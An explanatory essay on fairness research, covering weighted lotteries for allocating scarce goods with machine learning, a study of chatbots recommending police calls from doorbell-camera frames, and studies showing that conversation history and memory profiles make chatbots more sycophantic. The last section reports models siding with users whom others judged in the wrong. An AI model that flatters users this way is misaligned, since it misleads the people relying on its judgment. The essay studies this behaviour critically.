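In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) start their argument from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness itself is a reason to give it to them. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. The paper contrasts claims with utility, or overall benefit. A hospital that considers only utility gives its one kidney to whoever would benefit most and owes the other patients nothing. On Broome's view, the other patients still have claims, and the hospital treats them unfairly if it simply overrides those claims.

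People can share some goods in proportion to their claims. In an example from Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), two people with equal claims to some grain get half each. A donor heart can't be divided, so Broome proposes a lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. If Ann's claim to the heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, she has a 2/3 chance and he has 1/3. Broome includes Bryant because he thinks equal claims call for equal chances, so it would be strange if a claim just short of equal got no chance.

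In an invented example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, whom doctors expect to gain 10 and 8 years of life from it. If those years measure the strength of their claims, a lottery weighted by those claims gives them chances of 5/9 and 4/9. Choosing the first patient would gain 10 years. The lottery would gain (5/9 × 10) + (4/9 × 8), or about 9.1 years on average, so giving the second patient a chance loses about 0.9 years.

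In MIT News' *Study: When allocating scarce resources with AI, randomization can improve fairness*, Wilson calls projected lifespan "deeply uncertain" and says, "We want to leverage that level of uncertainty to tailor the randomization." If each patient's actual gain varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of three years, there is about a one in three chance that the second patient would benefit more.

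That makes a strict ranking look less authoritative, but if the forecasts are right on average, choosing the first patient still gains an average of 0.9 extra years, which a lottery would sometimes give up. Jain and colleagues suggest that under uncertainty "there may be no tradeoff at all". This seems right only if the forecasts are skewed, perhaps because the data understate what some patients would gain.

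Errors are a stronger reason to randomize when many institutions make similar decisions. Suppose three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally qualified applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 75 people get no interviews. If each employer draws lots separately, only about 42 people get none, although the number of interviews is the same. This is the homogenization problem from Wilson's pricing research, with job applicants in place of buyers.

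### Algorithmic pluralism

Wilson had already worked on that problem in a more philosophical paper, *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023). It applies legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of "bottlenecks", the narrow places people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it strictly controls access to many opportunities for many people, and legitimate if there is a good justification for how it does so.

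A bottleneck can be both legitimate and severe. In a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams, warriors receive everything their society values, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest is accurate and every child gets the same training, a child with other talents has no way to succeed. Jain and colleagues therefore give severity priority over legitimacy. They think that if too much depends on an algorithm, it may need changing even when it is accurate and well justified.

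They define algorithmic pluralism as a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity. This doesn't necessarily require many algorithms. Having ten employers use ten different models achieves little if all the models favor the same people, and a single algorithm could be enough if it gave many kinds of people a chance. It could do this by using randomness, which connects the idea to Broome's lotteries. The paper won a best paper award in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to MIT LIDS's *LIDS researchers win best paper award at ACM FAcct* (2024).

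A lottery can only partly achieve this, because it changes who gets through a bottleneck without widening it. If Williams's society chose its warriors by lot, everyone else would still have nothing. They would need other kinds of work that the society valued.

### When the stronger claim loses

The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines two patients and one dose of medicine. Without it, one patient will die and the other will lose a finger. A weighted lottery would sometimes save the finger and let the other patient die. Hooker thinks that would be very unfair to the patient who died, and it is hard to disagree. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about public services. It accepts that lotteries may be fairer as a procedure, but notes that they may be ethically or politically infeasible when some people's needs are far more acute.

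Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places. The 25 with the strongest claims get places outright, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the other 25. The remaining 125 have no chance of a place. This protects the strongest claims but departs from part of Broome's theory, since those 125 people may have claims too.

The researchers tested this on 2003 data about unemployed people in Switzerland. They wanted to direct job-search help and training to people who would otherwise remain unemployed for at least a year, as 44% of those in the data did. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those selected were long-term unemployed. Randomizing half the places near the cutoff lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points. Picking people entirely at random would have achieved about 44%, so the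 lottery reduced the model's improvement over random selection by roughly 4%.

They got even better results in some cases by using the model's instability to determine who entered the lottery. They trained 11 versions of the model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help automatically, and everyone else's chance equaled the share of versions that placed them there. With random forests, this randomized 32% of the places with a loss of 0.2 points.

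These results support Wilson's remark to MIT News that "oftentimes the tradeoff is relatively small". But it was small here partly because the predictions weren't very good, so people near the cutoff were nearly interchangeable. In the researchers' simulations, the tradeoff grew as the resource became scarcer, which matters for allocating kidneys.

Partial lotteries also have cutoffs. Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use them to award grants. Under some designs, a tiny change in one review can turn a guaranteed award into an equal draw among all applicants. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a design in which an applicant's chance of funding changes gradually with the score.

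### Appealing a lottery

A lottery gives rejected applicants no reason they can challenge, and people may also doubt that the draw was honest. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) describes suspicions of corruption and faked draws in affordable housing, which have led to calls for waitlists instead. Machine learning may make the distrust worse. Participants in a survey reported in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) strongly disliked using randomization to resolve disagreements between models, even though philosophers generally regard lotteries as a fair way to allocate scarce goods. People may dislike it because they expect a learning system to find the best answer.

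A well-run lottery could still allow appeals. Suppose the hospital in the kidney example draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the first patient wins if it is below 5/9, or about 0.556. The second patient loses, then learns that the doctors should have forecast 10 years instead of 8. The correct forecast would have given the patients equal claims and lowered the cutoff to 0.5. If the hospital recorded the number, anyone could check whether the mistake changed the result. With a draw of 0.3, the first patient would have won anyway, but with a draw of 0.53, the second patient would have received the kidney if the forecast had been right. The hospital couldn't take the kidney back, but it could give the second patient priority for the next one.

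The weights are harder to defend, because nobody knows exactly how much more an arm should count than a finger. Sharadin replies that only relative strengths matter, which people can sometimes judge, and that a theory of fairness needn't explain how to measure claims. That may save Broome's theory, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose numbers. Jain and colleagues argue that the same difficulty affects every method of allocation. But it affects weighted lotteries more than rankings, because a ranking only requires judging whose claim is stronger, while a weighted lottery also requires judging by how much.

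Wilson told MIT News that the people with a stake in an allocation should decide how much randomness to use, and that how they should decide is "another research question". Jain, not Wilson, said that fairness "may require some sort of randomization", but Wilson co-wrote a paper with much the same claim in its title.

The three researchers rule out lotteries in criminal justice. Defendants don't compete for a limited supply of acquittals, so a court should judge each case separately, and a random verdict would be unfair to the defendant.

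### Calling the police

Wilson's call for caution comes from a study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used 928 home-surveillance videos from 2019 that people had shared on the social network for Amazon's Ring cameras. Human annotators judged that 39.4% of the videos showed a theft or break-in. The researchers gave three models still frames from each video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

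| Share of "yes" answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a crime happening? | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Should the police be called? | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Same question, only videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up about 80% of its responses to the police question.

Recommending a call to the police when there is no crime isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a resident might reasonably report someone who seems to be planning one. The greater worry is that some recommendations only loosely matched what happened in the videos. In neighborhoods where most residents weren't white, Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time whether or not there was a crime. Gemini was about as likely to recommend calling them for someone who came to the door and left as for a thief.

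The evidence on neighborhoods is mixed. After the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's appearance and other neighborhood characteristics, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more residents were white. Claude showed no significant difference. But in a simpler comparison of videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white neighborhoods (65% of the time) than in others (52%). The models had no information about the neighborhoods beyond what was visible in the frames.

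In MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, Wilson says that the "move-fast, break-things modus operandi" of deploying generative AI everywhere "deserves much more thought since it could be quite harmful". She expects similar inconsistencies in health care, mortgage lending and hiring, which is plausible, but the study tested only one task. Jain suggests that the models may have learned only "arbitrary patterns or noise". Calacci says that companies test for the biases they already expect. A company that checked only for skin-tone bias would probably have missed the neighborhood differences, because darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police.

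A company might object that people also call the police for bad reasons. The study had no human comparison, so it can't be used to test that objection. The videos also weren't typical. People had chosen to share them on a network mostly about crime and safety, so false alarms might be rarer with ordinary visitors. But these gaps are reasons to run more tests before deployment, because the person at the door bears much of the risk of an unnecessary police visit and never agreed to the system.

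Developers have replaced all three models with much more capable ones, so the percentages are out of date. It is still unclear whether the pattern holds for current models. They are probably better at recognizing a theft, but that doesn't settle when someone should call the police, and a bias linked to a street's appearance could persist even if the models see better. Researchers could ask current models and a group of residents the same questions about the same videos.

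### Testing models in long conversations

Wilson's third position is about the conditions in which researchers test a model. Many tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or mirror its user, use a short prompt with no history. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real histories from 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and made an average of about 90 queries each. The paper appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

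The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a "memory profile", a summary of what the conversation revealed about the student.

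| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Agreement rose in four of the five models. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations raised agreement by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

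In a separate test, students rated two models' explanations of political topics. A conversation history didn't make the explanations closer to the students' views in general, but it did when the model could infer those views accurately.

"We found that context really does fundamentally change how these models operate," Wilson said in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. She said sycophancy didn't always increase, and she expected context to affect other behavior too. Wilson called for "better ways of capturing the dynamics and complexity" of long conversations. Calacci similarly said that researchers should evaluate models in the ways people actually use them.

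The sample of 38 participants is small. As the researchers write their regression, each change in the table is an estimate for participants who were neither men nor liberals, and only eight people fit that description. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, but a study this small could easily miss moderate ones. Increases of 33 and 45 points are still too large to dismiss. Their cause is a harder problem than the sample size, because the prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to personalize its answer. That instruction may have affected the results more than the information about the student did.

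Wang, Wu and colleagues later found large effects in newer models (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026). They scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on resistance to sycophancy. The average fell from about 87 with no personal information to 25 with both a user profile and memories of past conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49 to 12. The profile caused most of the drop, which fits the earlier result. However, the memories were synthetic, and answers lost points for moving toward the user's preferences, which is sometimes what a user reasonably wants.

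Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found mixed effects across nine models. Personal information made the models more emotionally validating, but in response to open-ended requests for advice it also made them more likely to challenge how users framed their problems. On dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, it had no significant effect on whether the models held users responsible. Kelley and Riedl built their user descriptions from random combinations of traits and did not tell the models how to use them. This makes it more likely that Jain and colleagues' instruction to personalize explains part of the increase they found.

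Tests with real users are slow and expensive, as Jain acknowledges, and synthetic users let researchers run thousands of cases. But the synthetic tests give conflicting results, partly because each supplies personal information in a different way, and only a comparison with real products can show which is closest to actual use. Outside researchers can't easily make that comparison because companies don't make their chatbots' memory features available through the interfaces researchers use, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles. A realistic test would need the companies' cooperation.
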